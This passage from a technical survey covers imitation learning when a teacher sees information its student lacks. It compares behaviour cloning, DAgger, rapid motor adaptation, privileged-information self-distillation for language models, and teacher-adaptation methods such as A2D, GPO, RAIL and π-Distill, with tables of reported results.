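Even a losing pull makes the student more confident in the arm it chose. In one of Ortega and colleagues' simulated games, the student chose the same wrong arm 19 times out of 20 and won five times. It settled on a wrong arm in two of its three games. When it treated its choices as interventions, it settled on the best arm in all three.

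A more reliable teacher makes the delusion worse. If the teacher chose the best arm 99% of the time, the student would treat its own choice as nearly 400-to-one evidence for that arm. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) found the same tendency in a similar game. Students trained on recordings matched the teacher under a wider range of conditions when the teacher made more mistakes. When they failed, they repeated their first choice even after 2,000 rounds of feedback.

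To test for this error, a program can choose the student's action at random, hide the result, and check that the student's beliefs about where the prize is do not change.

The student forecaster makes an error when it treats its own guess about the front as an observation. Ortega and colleagues argue that language models make the same error when they treat their own text as if a well-informed person had written it. They support this with an imagined conversation rather than an experiment.

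### What the teacher's corrections repair

DAgger, which trains the student on a growing collection of the teacher's corrections, removes the self-delusion. Suppose the student picks the left box at random and, before it opens the box, the teacher names the correct one. The teacher names each box in half the games, so the student learns that its choice reveals nothing about which box is correct. If the student opens the box and finds the frog, the teacher always names the other box, and the student learns to switch.

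The teacher's corrections also expose copying. The student that waits forever at the traffic light is wrong in only one of 400 recorded frames. But when it practises, it waits through 20 seconds of green, and the teacher tells it to go in all 200 of those frames. Similarly, the student learns to ignore the brake light after the teacher has told it many times to brake while the light was off.

Even an unlimited number of recordings can't replace these corrections. If the student chooses the left box and the recorded teacher chose the right one, the recording doesn't show what happens next. A recording that begins with the left box won't help, because the prize was on the left in that game. To correct the student, the teacher has to know where the prize is in the student's own game.

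Swamy and colleagues prove that a student trained on-policy can eventually match its teacher's reward per step if its history comes to reveal the hidden information and its early mistakes don't lose too much reward. They tested this with simulated robots that had to run at a target speed. The teacher knew that speed, but one student saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Giving students the last five time steps made behaviour cloning worse. DAgger did not show the same sharp decline, and with enough time the history helped it predict the teacher's actions.

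However, Ortega and colleagues also show that the corrected student still averages the teacher's actions wherever the student's observations don't determine the right action. In Poisoned Doors, no number of corrections will teach the student to enter the code, because the teacher never does. Swamy and colleagues cite a proof that this kind of training leads to the QMDP approximation, which gives no value to actions whose only benefit is information.

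In the corridor, a student trained on recordings keeps going in one direction because it treats its own first step as evidence of where the goal is. On-policy corrections remove this delusion, but the student then goes back to wandering and can take longer to reach the goal.

The weather reports show both effects in text. Suppose the student writes that the front moved south, and the teacher then gives a forecast from Thursday's data. If the teacher ignores the student's claim, its forecasts average 59%, and the student learns to forecast 59% whatever it has written. But the student will still make the claim about the front as often as before, and on-policy self-distillation has the same limit.

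### Cues the student's actions don't change

Corrections stop the student from relying on the brake light because the student's own behaviour breaks the link between the light and the right action. Other cues, such as background colour, don't depend on what the student does. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a real robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. The demonstrations contained both movements equally often, but each occurred more often with a particular background colour.

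The researchers tested the robot against the white background that usually went with horizontal pulls. It succeeded only 44% of the time, often pulling horizontally and making the upper book fall. A method called Cupid identified the demonstrations responsible, and rebalancing the data raised success to 84%. The student had followed the background, a misleading cue, even though it could see the upper book, which was the real reason for the choice of pull.

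DAgger might not have solved this. If the robot had practised with the same mix of backgrounds and books, a white background would still have predicted a horizontal pull as often as before. Engineers can detect the problem by changing the background without moving the books.

Camera views can mislead robots in the same way. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) studies robot models that learn to associate a particular view with a particular task. It changes what the model learns to predict instead of collecting more varied data. Changes to the camera, lighting, background or sensor noise reduced the resulting model's performance substantially less, on average, than that of comparable models.

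## Choosing what the teacher is shown

A student can't imitate a teacher that keeps acting on facts the student will never have. One remedy is to limit the teacher, before training starts, to information the student could work out for itself.

Robert and Qader draw the *recoverability criterion* from robotics. They argue that giving the teacher extra information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it observes when deployed, and harmful if the student has to assume or memorize it.

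### Two robots that recover what the teacher knew

*Learning by Cheating* mostly meets the criterion, because the student's camera shows most of what matters on the teacher's map for the next few seconds of driving. The student only has to recognize the differences that change the teacher's path, not reconstruct the whole map. For example, the camera can't see a parked car behind the student, but the teacher's path rarely depends on it. A pedestrian behind a van is also out of the camera's view but can change the path, so Nguyen and colleagues hid such pedestrians from their expert in *LEAD*.

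The student therefore needs only I(A; X\* | X) = 0, which means that nothing it is missing would change the teacher's action. This is a weaker condition than H(X\* | X) = 0, which would mean that the student can work out everything the teacher sees.

Some hidden quantities leave no trace in a single observation. A four-legged robot can't see how slippery the ground is or how much its load weighs, but both affect how its legs respond. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) built a method called rapid motor adaptation (RMA) around this fact:

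1. In a simulator, an encoder network reads 17 properties of the robot and the ground, such as friction, payload and motor strength, and compresses them into eight numbers, z. A walking policy reads z along with the robot's own state. Reinforcement learning trains both networks.
2. A third network, φ, learns to predict z from the last half-second of the robot's states and actions. It minimizes ‖φ(history) − z‖² while the robot walks on its predictions, so the training is on-policy.
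3. The real robot uses the same walking policy, with φ(history) in place of z.

The student keeps the teacher's walking policy and learns only to supply the missing input. It doesn't have to estimate all 17 properties, because the encoder can give the same z to two combinations of friction and payload that require the same gait. The robot trained entirely in simulation, then walked on rocky, slippery and soft ground without further training.

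RMA still averages. If data from the last half-second fits both ice and gravel, squared error makes φ predict a z between the two, and the robot walks as if on an intermediate surface. But each step gives it more evidence about the ground.

### Where the criterion is only a rule of thumb

Half of the criterion follows from the policy averaging result. If x determines the teacher's answer, averaging over cases with the same x gives that answer, and a student with enough capacity and data can match it.

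The other half of the claim, that information the student can't recover does harm, has clear exceptions. A forecast made on Thursday is a good target for a student that must forecast the same event on Monday. A student can drive well without hearing the driver's favourite song, which doesn't affect the driving. A language model can memorize facts about a recent earthquake that it could not have deduced.

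Recoverable information may also not help if the student recovers it too late. In the corridor, for example, the student learns where the goal is only after a search that its teacher never demonstrates. RMA avoids this problem because the robot learns about the ground just by walking. The criterion is more useful if engineers check whether the student can recover the information by the time it makes each decision.

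Whether a student can recover a mathematics solution depends on its ability and token budget. Measuring the student's forward KL on held-out problems gives a partial check, because the information the student can't recover accounts for at most that much of the gap between teacher and student.

### Five kinds of information for a larger teacher

*DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of extra information, using the same models and training data for each. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model taught a 1.7-billion-parameter one. The tests were C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, and LiveBench, a general benchmark.

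| What the teacher reads besides the problem | C-Eval | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.0 | 39.4 |
| The final answer | 59.5 | 36.7 |
| Hints for each step, with the working | 63.1 | 38.9 |
| Hints for each step, without the working | 71.3 | 49.8 |
| A summary of the hints | 65.8 | 43.6 |

The student scored 60.4 on C-Eval before training, so learning from a teacher that had the answer slightly lowered its score. When the teacher saw hints without the working, the student scored 8.3 points higher than it did with a teacher that had no extra information. This fits the criterion, since a student is more likely to think of the next step by itself than to guess the final result.

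The gain is partly specific to DOPD, which also gives the hints to a copy of the student and uses the two informed models to decide how strongly to train on each token. Without any hints, this procedure scored lower than ordinary on-policy distillation, which reached 65.2 on C-Eval. The best hints raised the score 6.1 points above that ordinary baseline. Yu and colleagues also report a second result for training without extra information, 63.6 on C-Eval and 38.3 on LiveBench, which suggests that differences of about a point mean little.

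The hints came from GPT-5.4, a much more capable model than either the teacher or the student, so some of the benefit may come from GPT-5.4's skill at breaking problems into steps.

The final answer was harmful in some settings, but it helped when Yu and colleagues trained models on questions about images. The student scored 64.6 on RealWorldQA when its teacher had the answer, compared with 63.2 when the teacher did not. Labelled boxes around the relevant objects worked best, raising the score to 67.4. The boxes fit the criterion well because the student can find the objects in the image.

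### Corrections that follow the student's own steps

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found that a teacher can be shown the answer and still teach well. The student was Qwen3-1.7B, and the teacher was the same model given either a reference solution or a critique of the student's attempt. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote each critique by copying the student's correct steps word for word, replacing the first wrong step, and continuing from there in the student's style.

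| Training | Average correct | Majority vote correct | At least one of 12 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.7% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Critique | 35.8% | 56.7% | 90.0% |

The average score was 5.3 points higher with critiques than with reference solutions, and 16.1 points higher than with GRPO. But the test had only 30 problems, so the difference between critiques and solutions in the last column is one problem. Kara and Ersoy also picked the best checkpoint separately for each score, using the test problems.

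By the recoverability criterion, a critique shouldn't work better than a solution, because the critic has read the reference solution and is instructed to include the final answer in every critique. Robert and Qader nevertheless classify the critique as information the student can reconstruct.

A better explanation is that the critique follows the student's own solution. A reference solution may use different notation or another method, so a teacher shown it assigns lower probability to the student's tokens even where the student is right. A teacher shown the critique leaves the probabilities of those tokens unchanged and concentrates the correction on the mistake.

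The exact wording matters because language models tend to repeat text already in their context. When a critique quoted the wrong step before correcting it, the teacher favoured the wrong step. When it called a step correct without quoting it, the teacher lowered the probability of the student's correct wording. The choice of what to show the teacher therefore depends on the form of the information, which also determines which tokens the teacher changes, as well as on what the student can infer.

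### From a full solution to a problem category

*What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared full solutions with much shorter hints in OPSD. A large model read each problem and its solution, then wrote three hints that left out the answer. One named a strategy, such as a theorem to use. Another suggested a way to look at the problem without choosing a method. The vaguest gave only the area of mathematics and the type of object involved. Another teacher saw only the final answer.

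They trained three sizes of Qwen3 for 200 steps. Each score below is the average of the student's best results on three mathematics competitions.

| What the teacher reads besides the problem | Average length in tokens | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Student before training) | | 35.9 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| Full solution | 657 | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Strategy | 39 | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
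| Way to look at the problem | 25 | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Category | 18 | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Final answer | | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |

The differences between hints are small. Tian and colleagues repeated three of the conditions with three random seeds. The category hint beat the full solution with every seed for the two larger students, by 0.96 and 0.49 points on average, but the two hints did equally well on average for the smallest. The best hint also varied between tasks, and mixing hints did not beat the best single kind.

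Surprisingly, students gained about as much from the category as from a full solution. A student can usually tell from the problem that it concerns, say, integers or triangles, so the category easily meets the criterion but should teach the student very little.

Most of the gain over the untrained model therefore probably comes from another source. As in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the teacher had its thinking mode on while the student had it off, so the student could learn from that difference alone. The main comparison doesn't include a student trained by a teacher without a hint, so it doesn't show how large this effect was.

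Tian and colleagues also tested whether the KL between teacher and student could identify the best hint before training. The full solution produced the largest KL at every size but the best student only at the smallest, so the hint that changed the teacher most was not always the best one for training the student.

Showing the teacher the final answer was harmful in DOPD's text experiment, but here it came within 0.2 points of showing the full solution for the two larger students. The experiments differ in teacher size, use of thinking mode and training loss, so neither is enough to tell whether showing the answer helps in general.

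### Keeping only part of a solution's influence

Engineers can also show the teacher a full solution and then filter its predictions. Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, uses two copies of the teacher for this. One reads the first half of the solution without the final answer, and the other reads all of it. If their probabilities for token k are aₖ and pₖ, the student's target is

log tₖ = log aₖ + λ(log pₖ − log aₖ) − log Z

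where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With λ = 0 the student learns from the half-informed teacher, and with λ = 1 from the fully informed one. The method, AR-OPD (anchored residual on-policy distillation), normally uses λ = 0.6.

Robert and Qader print the formula without the logarithms. This omission makes a large difference for tokens that are very unlikely under the half-informed teacher. Suppose that teacher gives a probability of 0.1% to a token that states the answer immediately, while the fully informed teacher gives it 90%. Zhang's formula, which includes the logarithms, gives that token 19%, but an ordinary weighted average would give it 54%. The logarithms therefore help stop the student from jumping to an answer it hasn't derived.

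On average over seven tests in mathematics, programming, chemistry and medicine, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 58.2 before training. It scored 65.2 after learning from the half-informed teacher, 67.9 from the fully informed one, and 70.3 with AR-OPD. However, the two mathematics scores in that average match different values of λ in Zhang's own comparison:

| λ | MATH500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 71.2 | 50.0 |
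| 0.6 | 71.6 | 57.5 |
| 0.8 | 74.6 | 55.0 |
| 1.0 | 71.8 | 55.0 |
| 1.2 | 69.0 | 50.0 |

The average uses 74.6 and 57.5, but no single λ achieves both. Using one λ for both would reduce the advantage over the fully informed teacher from 2.3 points to about 1.9.

AR-OPD also reduced shortcuts such as citing an unseen solution. The count averaged 7.5 over training, compared with 13.0 for ordinary OPSD, and was 18 at the end, compared with 23. Some shortcuts probably remain because the half-informed teacher also has an example solution in its prompt, so the filter can't remove habits that the two teachers share.

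### Subtracting what the solution alone would suggest

Thinking models need a different kind of filter, since full solutions cost Kaur and colleagues' five thinking models between 0.8 and 6.4 points. Shen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Purified OPSD*, try to remove the part of the teacher's advice that comes from the solution alone. They run the original model with three different prompts:

- with only the problem, which gives probabilities bₖ
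- with the problem and the solution, which gives pₖ
- with the solution but not the problem, which gives rₖ

The student's target is then

tₖ ∝ bₖ (pₖ / rₖ)^(1/β)

A larger β keeps the target closer to the original model. If adding the problem to the solution doesn't change a prediction, pₖ equals rₖ and the target is bₖ.

Suppose the model has finished a calculation and can write either "So" or "Wait". Given only the problem, it assigns "Wait" a probability of 40%. Given the solution, it assigns 5%, with or without the problem. Ordinary OPSD would train the student toward 5%, but the filtered target stays at 40%, so the student keeps checking its work.

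The filter can also remove useful advice. Suppose the original model gives 80% to the correct result "14" and 20% to "16". The teacher gives "14" 99% with the problem and solution, and 99.5% with the solution alone. With β = 1, the formula lowers the target for "14" to 67%, because seeing the problem made the teacher slightly less certain. (The method adds a stabilizing step to this formula.)

Shen and colleagues justify the subtraction by splitting the teacher's influence on the student's probabilities qₖ into two parts:

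log pₖ − log qₖ = (log rₖ − log qₖ) + (log pₖ − log rₖ)

They treat the first part as memorized shortcuts and the second as advice the student can use on new problems. In their measurements, the first part was larger than the total, and the second partly cancelled it. But rₖ appears in both parts with opposite signs, so if removing the problem makes the model's predictions erratic, both parts become large and cancel each other, even if the solution contains no shortcuts.

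The results are more convincing than this diagnosis. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* independently tested the method on Qwen3 models with thinking mode on for both the teacher and the student. After 100 steps, students trained with filtering scored 0.74 to 1.86 points above the original models, while ordinary OPSD students scored 1.92 to 3.57 points below them.

In this setting, a teacher without the solution would be identical to the original model and teach the student nothing. Keeping the target close to bₖ could therefore prevent a loss, but the gain had to come from the solution. With the same forward KL for both targets, training an OLMo model on the filtered target raised its score from 55.8 to 58.5, while training on the unfiltered target lowered it to 52.4.

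### Withdrawing the information gradually

Training can also begin with a lot of extra information and then take it away. Li, Koyamada and colleagues (2020) did this with Suphx, a mahjong program. Mahjong players see their own tiles and everyone's discards, but not their opponents' hands or the tiles still to be drawn. A program that can see all of these soon becomes very strong, but Li and colleagues found that training a program with only a player's view to copy it didn't work well.

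They used *oracle guiding* instead. A single policy receives both the visible tiles x and the hidden ones x\*, but a random mask m blanks out some of the hidden information:

π(a | x, m · x\*), where each entry of m is 1 with probability γ and 0 otherwise

Li and colleagues started training with γ = 1 and gradually lowered it to 0, at which point the policy saw only what a normal player sees. They then trained the policy further at a tenth of the learning rate.

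Training optimizes reward from the games throughout, so the final policy doesn't have to average the actions of a player who sees every hand. It can learn to play safe when it suspects an opponent is close to winning, which that player never needs to do.

OPSD has no reward to take over in this way. If the teacher is a frozen copy of the student and both use the same thinking mode, withdrawing all the extra information turns the teacher back into the original model. Further training would then undo what the student has learned. Withdrawing the information completely therefore requires a reward, a teacher that changes during training, or stopping in time.

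A method called ATESD (adaptive teacher exposure for self-distillation) hides only part of the solution from the teacher. According to Robert and Qader, a small controller shows the teacher less of the reasoning when the student is improving quickly and more when progress stalls. They report gains of 0.95 to 2.33 points on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In experiments where the share of reasoning shown was fixed, showing all of it was not reliably best.

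Tian and colleagues note that ATESD always shows the teacher the final answer, so the teacher may still rarely check its results, however much of the reasoning the controller hides. In their test on the 4-billion-parameter model, a teacher given the answer and a fixed 10% of the solution produced a student that scored 63.9, slightly higher than with the full solution but lower than with any of the three short hints.

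### Effects and costs

The effects below come from different models and tests, so their sizes are not comparable between rows.

| What the teacher sees | Can the student recover it? | Measured effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of the surroundings | mostly, from the camera image | student completed every task in the original CARLA benchmark | a simulator |
| Friction, payload and motor strength | yes, after a short walk | robot walked on varied real ground without further training | a simulator and a network to estimate them |
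| Full solution | only if it could solve the problem | loss of 0.8 to 6.4 points in thinking models (Kaur and colleagues); gain of 3.2 to 8.0 with the student's thinking mode off (Tian and colleagues) | a written solution for each problem |
| Final answer | only if it could solve the problem | 3.5 points below no extra information on C-Eval, 1.4 above it on RealWorldQA (Yu and colleagues) | a known answer |
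| Hints for each step, without the working | often | 8.3 points above no extra information on C-Eval (Yu and colleagues) | a strong model to write and check the hints |
| Problem category | usually | 0.5 to 1.0 points above the full solution in larger students, no difference in the smallest (Tian and colleagues) | a solution and a model to condense it |
| Critique of the student's attempt | partly, since it includes the answer | 5.3 points above the reference solution, on 30 problems (Kara and Ersoy) | a large model to criticize every attempt |
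| Half the solution, plus part of the other half's influence | partly | about 2 points above the full solution (Zhang) | two teacher passes over each attempt |
| Full solution, minus what it suggests without the problem | partly, if the filter works as intended | 0.7 to 1.9 points above the original model (*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*) | three passes of the original model over each attempt |

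## Adapting the teacher to what the student can follow

A teacher can keep all its extra information and still demonstrate behavior the student can imitate, if engineers train it to account for the student's limits. In Poisoned Doors, such a teacher would enter the code for door 1, even though its information identifies the door with a reward of 2, because door 1 is the best choice available to the student.

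Suppose the teacher enters the code in a share c of the games and opens the good door in the rest. Its own average reward is 2 − c. Its student learns to enter the code with probability c and otherwise opens doors 2, 3 and 4 equally often, which earns

c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−2/3) = −2/3 + (5/3)c

As c rises from 0 to 1, the teacher's reward falls by 1 and the student's rises by 5/3, until both earn 1. At c = 1, the fully adapted teacher does not use its knowledge of the good door.

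The idea goes back to *guided policy search*, which Levine and Koltun introduced in 2013. As Li, Xie and Lu (2025) describe it in *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, an optimizer finds a controller whose action at each moment is a linear function of the state plus noise, and a neural network learns to copy it. Later versions also penalize differences between the controller and the network, so the optimizer drops movements that the network can't reproduce.

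### Judging the expert by its student's reward

*Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of crossing a frozen lake with a patch of weak ice. The expert knows where the patch is, so it crosses the ice and avoids the patch. A student that can't see the patch should walk around the lake, but the expert never demonstrates that. In a second task, Tiger Door, the student should first press a button that reveals the hazard. The reward is −2 for each action, 20 for reaching the goal and −100 for hitting the hazard.

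| | Informed expert | Student that imitates it | Best possible student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 10.66 | −26.6 | 4 |
| Tiger Door | 6 | −54 | 2 |

Their method, adaptive asymmetric DAgger (A2D), trains the expert to maximize the reward of the student that copies it. Write p̄_θ(a | x) for the policy average p̄ when the expert has weights θ, with the student's past observations and actions included in x. The objective is

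J(θ) = E[Σₐ p̄_θ(a | x) Q(x, a)]

where Q(x, a) is the total reward to expect if the student takes action a after seeing x and then follows the average policy. In each round the student acts, the expert's weights change to raise J, and the student copies the revised expert in the situations it reached.

The expert still reads x\*, but the value of an action depends only on x. In Poisoned Doors, the student can't tell the good door from the two bad ones, so opening the good door is worth −2/3 to the expert instead of 2, while entering the code is worth 1.

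Warrington and colleagues prove that A2D converges to the best possible student if every update is exact, the best student policy is the average of some expert's policy, and the student's network can represent such averages.

The requirement on the expert can fail in the corridor. Suppose the expert's only inputs are the current position and the location of the goal, which is on the left. While the student is searching to the right, the expert must output "right" at position 3. When the student comes back from the empty right end, the expert must output "left" at the same position. It can't do both unless the student's history is also an input.

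Exact updates are also hard to achieve. When a student opens the good door, the observed reward is 2, although the average is −2/3. Warrington and colleagues acknowledge that estimating values from such rewards can bias the expert's updates, but they consider the bias small in most environments.

A2D reached the best possible reward in both small tasks, while reinforcement learning using only the student's observations did not within the same budget. In a CARLA driving test, a child ran out from behind a parked truck in half the trials. The original expert braked only if there was a child, so its student drove past the truck too fast to stop. A2D learned more slowly than plain imitation but earned more reward and avoided the collisions. *LEAD*, by contrast, built similar caution into its expert by hand.

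### A penalty for leaving the student behind

Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, keep the teacher's ordinary reward r and subtract a penalty wherever the student's policy q differs from the teacher's policy p:

maximize E[r − λ KL(p‖q)]

Including the penalty in the reward steers the teacher away from situations where the student can't follow it. The gradient of the KL also directly changes how the teacher acts in the situations it reaches.

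The weight λ must be large enough to change the teacher's behavior. In Poisoned Doors, a teacher that always opens the good door has a KL divergence of log 3, or 1.10, from a student that has learned the teacher's average behavior. With λ = 1, that teacher scores 2 − 1.10 = 0.90, so entering the code for a reward of 1 is better. With λ = 0.5, it scores 1.45, so opening the good door is still better, and its student still earns −2/3. But a very large λ keeps the teacher close to a student that has not learned anything yet.

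Computing the penalty directly would require rendering a camera image for the student at every simulation step. Messikommer and colleagues avoid this with a *proxy student*, a network that takes the teacher's inputs and predicts what the student would do. The simulator then renders images for only some of the steps. In a separate alignment phase, the student learns from these images to match the teacher's internal features, and the proxy learns to match the student's. All three networks share the final layers, which turn features into actions and are trained only through the teacher's reinforcement learning.

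They tested the method on a quadrotor avoiding pillars and a robot arm opening a drawer. The table shows the students' success rates.

| | Quadrotor | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5% | 16% |
| DAgger | 8% | 34% |
| Shared layers, teacher not adapted | 38% | 61% |
| Shared layers, teacher adapted | 46% | 88% |

(For the drawer, the paper's text gives 77% instead of 88%.)

The adapted quadrotor turned its camera toward where it was flying, and the adapted arm kept the drawer handle in view. But much of the improvement over DAgger came from the shared layers. On the quadrotor, adapting the teacher added eight points, which is less than the variation between the three runs without adaptation. The drawer result is stronger evidence for adapting the teacher. The adapted teacher still opened the drawer every time, because a robot can do this in several ways, some of which don't block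 the camera.

### Starting each round from the student's policy

Guided Policy Optimization (GPO), the method of Li and colleagues, repeatedly resets the teacher to the student's policy. Each round has four steps:

1. The teacher acts and collects data.
2. Reinforcement learning improves the teacher, which can use the privileged information.
3. The student copies the improved teacher.
4. The teacher goes back to the student's policy, so it again acts the same way in all cases that look alike to the student.

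Li and colleagues give an example with two doors. In half the games, the left door gives a reward of 2 and the right door gives nothing. In the other half, the right door gives 1 and the left door gives nothing. A student that can't tell which game it is in gets an average reward of 0.75 by copying a fully informed teacher, but would get 1 by always choosing left.

Suppose both policies start at 50–50, and a training step multiplies the probability of each door by exp(η × reward) before rescaling. With η = 0.1, the teacher chooses left 55.0% of the time when left pays and 47.5% when it doesn't. The student learns the average, 51.2%, and the next round starts from there. The larger reward causes the larger change, so the student gradually learns to choose left. With η = 10, the teacher is almost certain of the right answer in both cases, so the average is 50% again.

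Li and colleagues prove that GPO gives the student the same update as a standard method of reinforcement learning applied to the student itself. Their proof uses the reverse KL when the student copies the teacher, while their implementation uses the forward KL. A calculation for the two doors shows that this matters only for large steps:

| η | Student chooses left after one round, forward KL | Same, reverse KL |
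|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| 1 | 57.5% | 62.2% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 99.3% |

The reverse KL leads to the geometric mean, which averages the rewards inside the exponent, so the student favors the better door at any step size.

In practice, a full reset would often hinder the teacher, so Li and colleagues only keep it close to the student. One version raises the weight of a KL penalty when the two policies are far apart and lowers it when they are close. Both main versions also train the student directly on the reward.

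These versions of GPO generally did best on simulated robots with noisy sensors and no velocity readings. A version that trained the student by imitation alone did worse than reinforcement learning in which only the value estimates used the full state, so some of GPO's success on these tasks comes from training the student on its own reward. But on a memory task, imitating a constrained teacher worked better than training on reward.

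GPO also did well on most of 15 memory tasks but failed on some of the hardest. On those, the student's network didn't retain the information it needed, and a loose limit let the teacher move too far beyond what the student could follow. Li and colleagues think A2D has a similar weakness, because it never explicitly moves the expert back toward the student.

### Removing what only the teacher can see

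*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) leaves the reward unchanged and restricts the information that reaches the teacher's policy. Two encoder networks turn the teacher's and the student's observations into vectors. Training pulls the two vectors for the same moment together and pushes vectors for different moments apart, which favours information that both observations contain. A single policy learns from the teacher's vectors by reinforcement learning, and the student later uses the same policy with its own vectors.

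The reward must not influence the encoders. If it does, they learn to pass on the teacher's private information because that raises the teacher's reward. In Corners, where the goal is in one of a grid's four corners and only the teacher sees which, letting the reward influence the encoders cut the student's success rate from 100% to 28%. Without that influence, a separate network could predict the goal from the teacher's vectors only 25.4% of the time, about chance level.

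The other tasks were TunnelVision, in which the student must turn to see obstacles; CollectHealth, a navigation task in a 3D room; and QuarterCheetah, a task with a running robot that the student sees in partly masked images. One of the baselines, COSIL, comes from *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) and adds agreement with a fixed teacher to the student's reward. The table gives the students' total reward for QuarterCheetah and their success rates for the other tasks.

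| | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% | −268 |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% | −484 |
| COSIL | 28% | 0% | 8% | −308 |
| Student-Informed Teacher Training | 37% | 74% | 49% | 721 |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% | 2,510 |
| Reinforcement learning, student's view only | 100% | 100% | 78% | 1,824 |

RAIL clearly beat the other imitation methods, but on the two grid tasks reinforcement learning without a teacher did just as well. RAIL's advantage is in the image tasks, where learning from compact inputs is easier. Mammadov and colleagues offer no guarantee that the encoders remove all the private information.

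RAIL's teacher also succeeded every time in Corners, but success rates don't measure how much adapting the teacher slows it down. An informed teacher needs 4 steps to reach the goal on this 9-by-9 grid. A teacher that doesn't know the goal and visits the corners in turn needs 16 on average and at most 28. Both finish within the 60-step limit, so both count as successes.

### One language model as both teacher and student

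In OPSD, the teacher usually has no incentive to write what its student could have written. Penaloza and colleagues add that incentive in *π-Distill*, which trains one set of weights in both roles. With privileged information in the prompt, the model is the teacher p, and without it the model is the student q. The teacher makes the attempts, and two objectives use them:

J_teacher = E[R] − β KL(p‖q)

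J_student = E[(q/p) R] − β KL(p‖q)

R is the reward for an attempt, and the ratio q/p gives more weight to attempts that the student would have been likely to make. The first objective updates the model through the teacher's prompt and the second through the student's. A parameter α mixes them:

J = α J_teacher + (1 − α) J_student

The tasks and the teacher's extra information were the same as in their OPSD experiments. That information came from successful attempts by a larger model, DeepSeek-chat-v3.1. The table shows success rates for Qwen3-8B, with customer service split into shop and airline tasks. Qwen3-8B did not train on the airline tasks.

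| Training | Travel | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 23.9% | 6.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the larger model's full reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 32.3% | 29.1% | 8.0% |
| OPSD with reward | 37.5% | 27.3% | 14.0% |
| π-Distill, α = 0 | 40.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% |
| π-Distill, α = 0.5 | 41.1% | 30.6% | 7.3% |
| π-Distill, α = 1 | 44.1% | 29.7% | 9.3% |

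The gain in travel planning is large, but on the shop tasks the lead over fine-tuning with full reasoning is about the size of the variation between runs. The 50 airline tasks are too few to rank the methods.

With α = 1, the objective doesn't train the student directly, yet this version was the best at planning trips. The student benefits from what the teacher learns because they share weights. Sharing weights can also make the method fail. When the prompt contained only tool names, the teacher sometimes learned to ignore the privileged information and became nearly identical to the student early in training. The result was worse than with reinforcement learning alone. Penaloza and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when there is no time to compare settings, because it was the worst choice in only one of 16 comparisons.

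### What adaptation costs

All these methods require a teacher that engineers can retrain. *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* points out that A2D needs an expert that learns from scratch alongside the student. That rules out human demonstrators and finished programs. An adapted teacher also suits only one kind of student, so moving a robot's camera may mean retraining both teacher and student.

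The teacher often gets weaker as well. In QuarterCheetah, Student-Informed Teacher Training reduced the teacher's total reward from 2,187 to 963. But RAIL's teacher reached 2,628, so a restricted teacher can sometimes learn better than an unrestricted one. A weaker teacher is acceptable if only the student will be used, but anyone who also needs the informed policy has to keep a separate copy.

Adapting the teacher also requires a reward, which could be used to train the student directly. Using a teacher is worthwhile only if its information makes good behaviour easier to find. For example, a robot that knows where the obstacles are can learn to fly before it learns to interpret images. But in Poisoned Doors, knowing the good door doesn't help find the code, so a teacher that starts without the code must search the same 59,049 possibilities as its student.

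## Deciding how far to follow the teacher and when to use reward

When engineers can't adapt the teacher, the student has to follow the advice it can use and learn the rest another way, usually by reinforcement learning.

A common approach is to imitate first and switch to reward later. In the Poisoned Doors task, this is worse than never imitating. Imitation teaches the student to avoid door 1, so it later has to unlearn that and then find the ten-digit code by chance. Mixing the two losses in fixed proportions also has a drawback, because a student may need the teacher in some situations and the reward in others.

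### Measuring where the student can imitate

ADVISOR, the method of Weihs and colleagues, sets the mixture separately for each situation:

1. The student's network gets a second output, the auxiliary actor. It reads the same x as the student and trains only to imitate the teacher.
2. In each situation, a program computes the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities p and the auxiliary actor's probabilities u.
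3. The program turns this divergence into a weight between 0 and 1: w = exp(−α KL(p‖u)).
4. The student's main output trains on both losses, in proportions set by the weight:

L = E[w H(p, q) + (1 − w) L_RL]

Here H(p, q) is the imitation loss and L_RL is the reinforcement learning loss. The method needs a separate auxiliary actor because the main output may differ from the teacher for a good reason, such as when its action is better than the teacher's. Once trained, the auxiliary actor differs from the teacher mainly where x doesn't determine the teacher's action.

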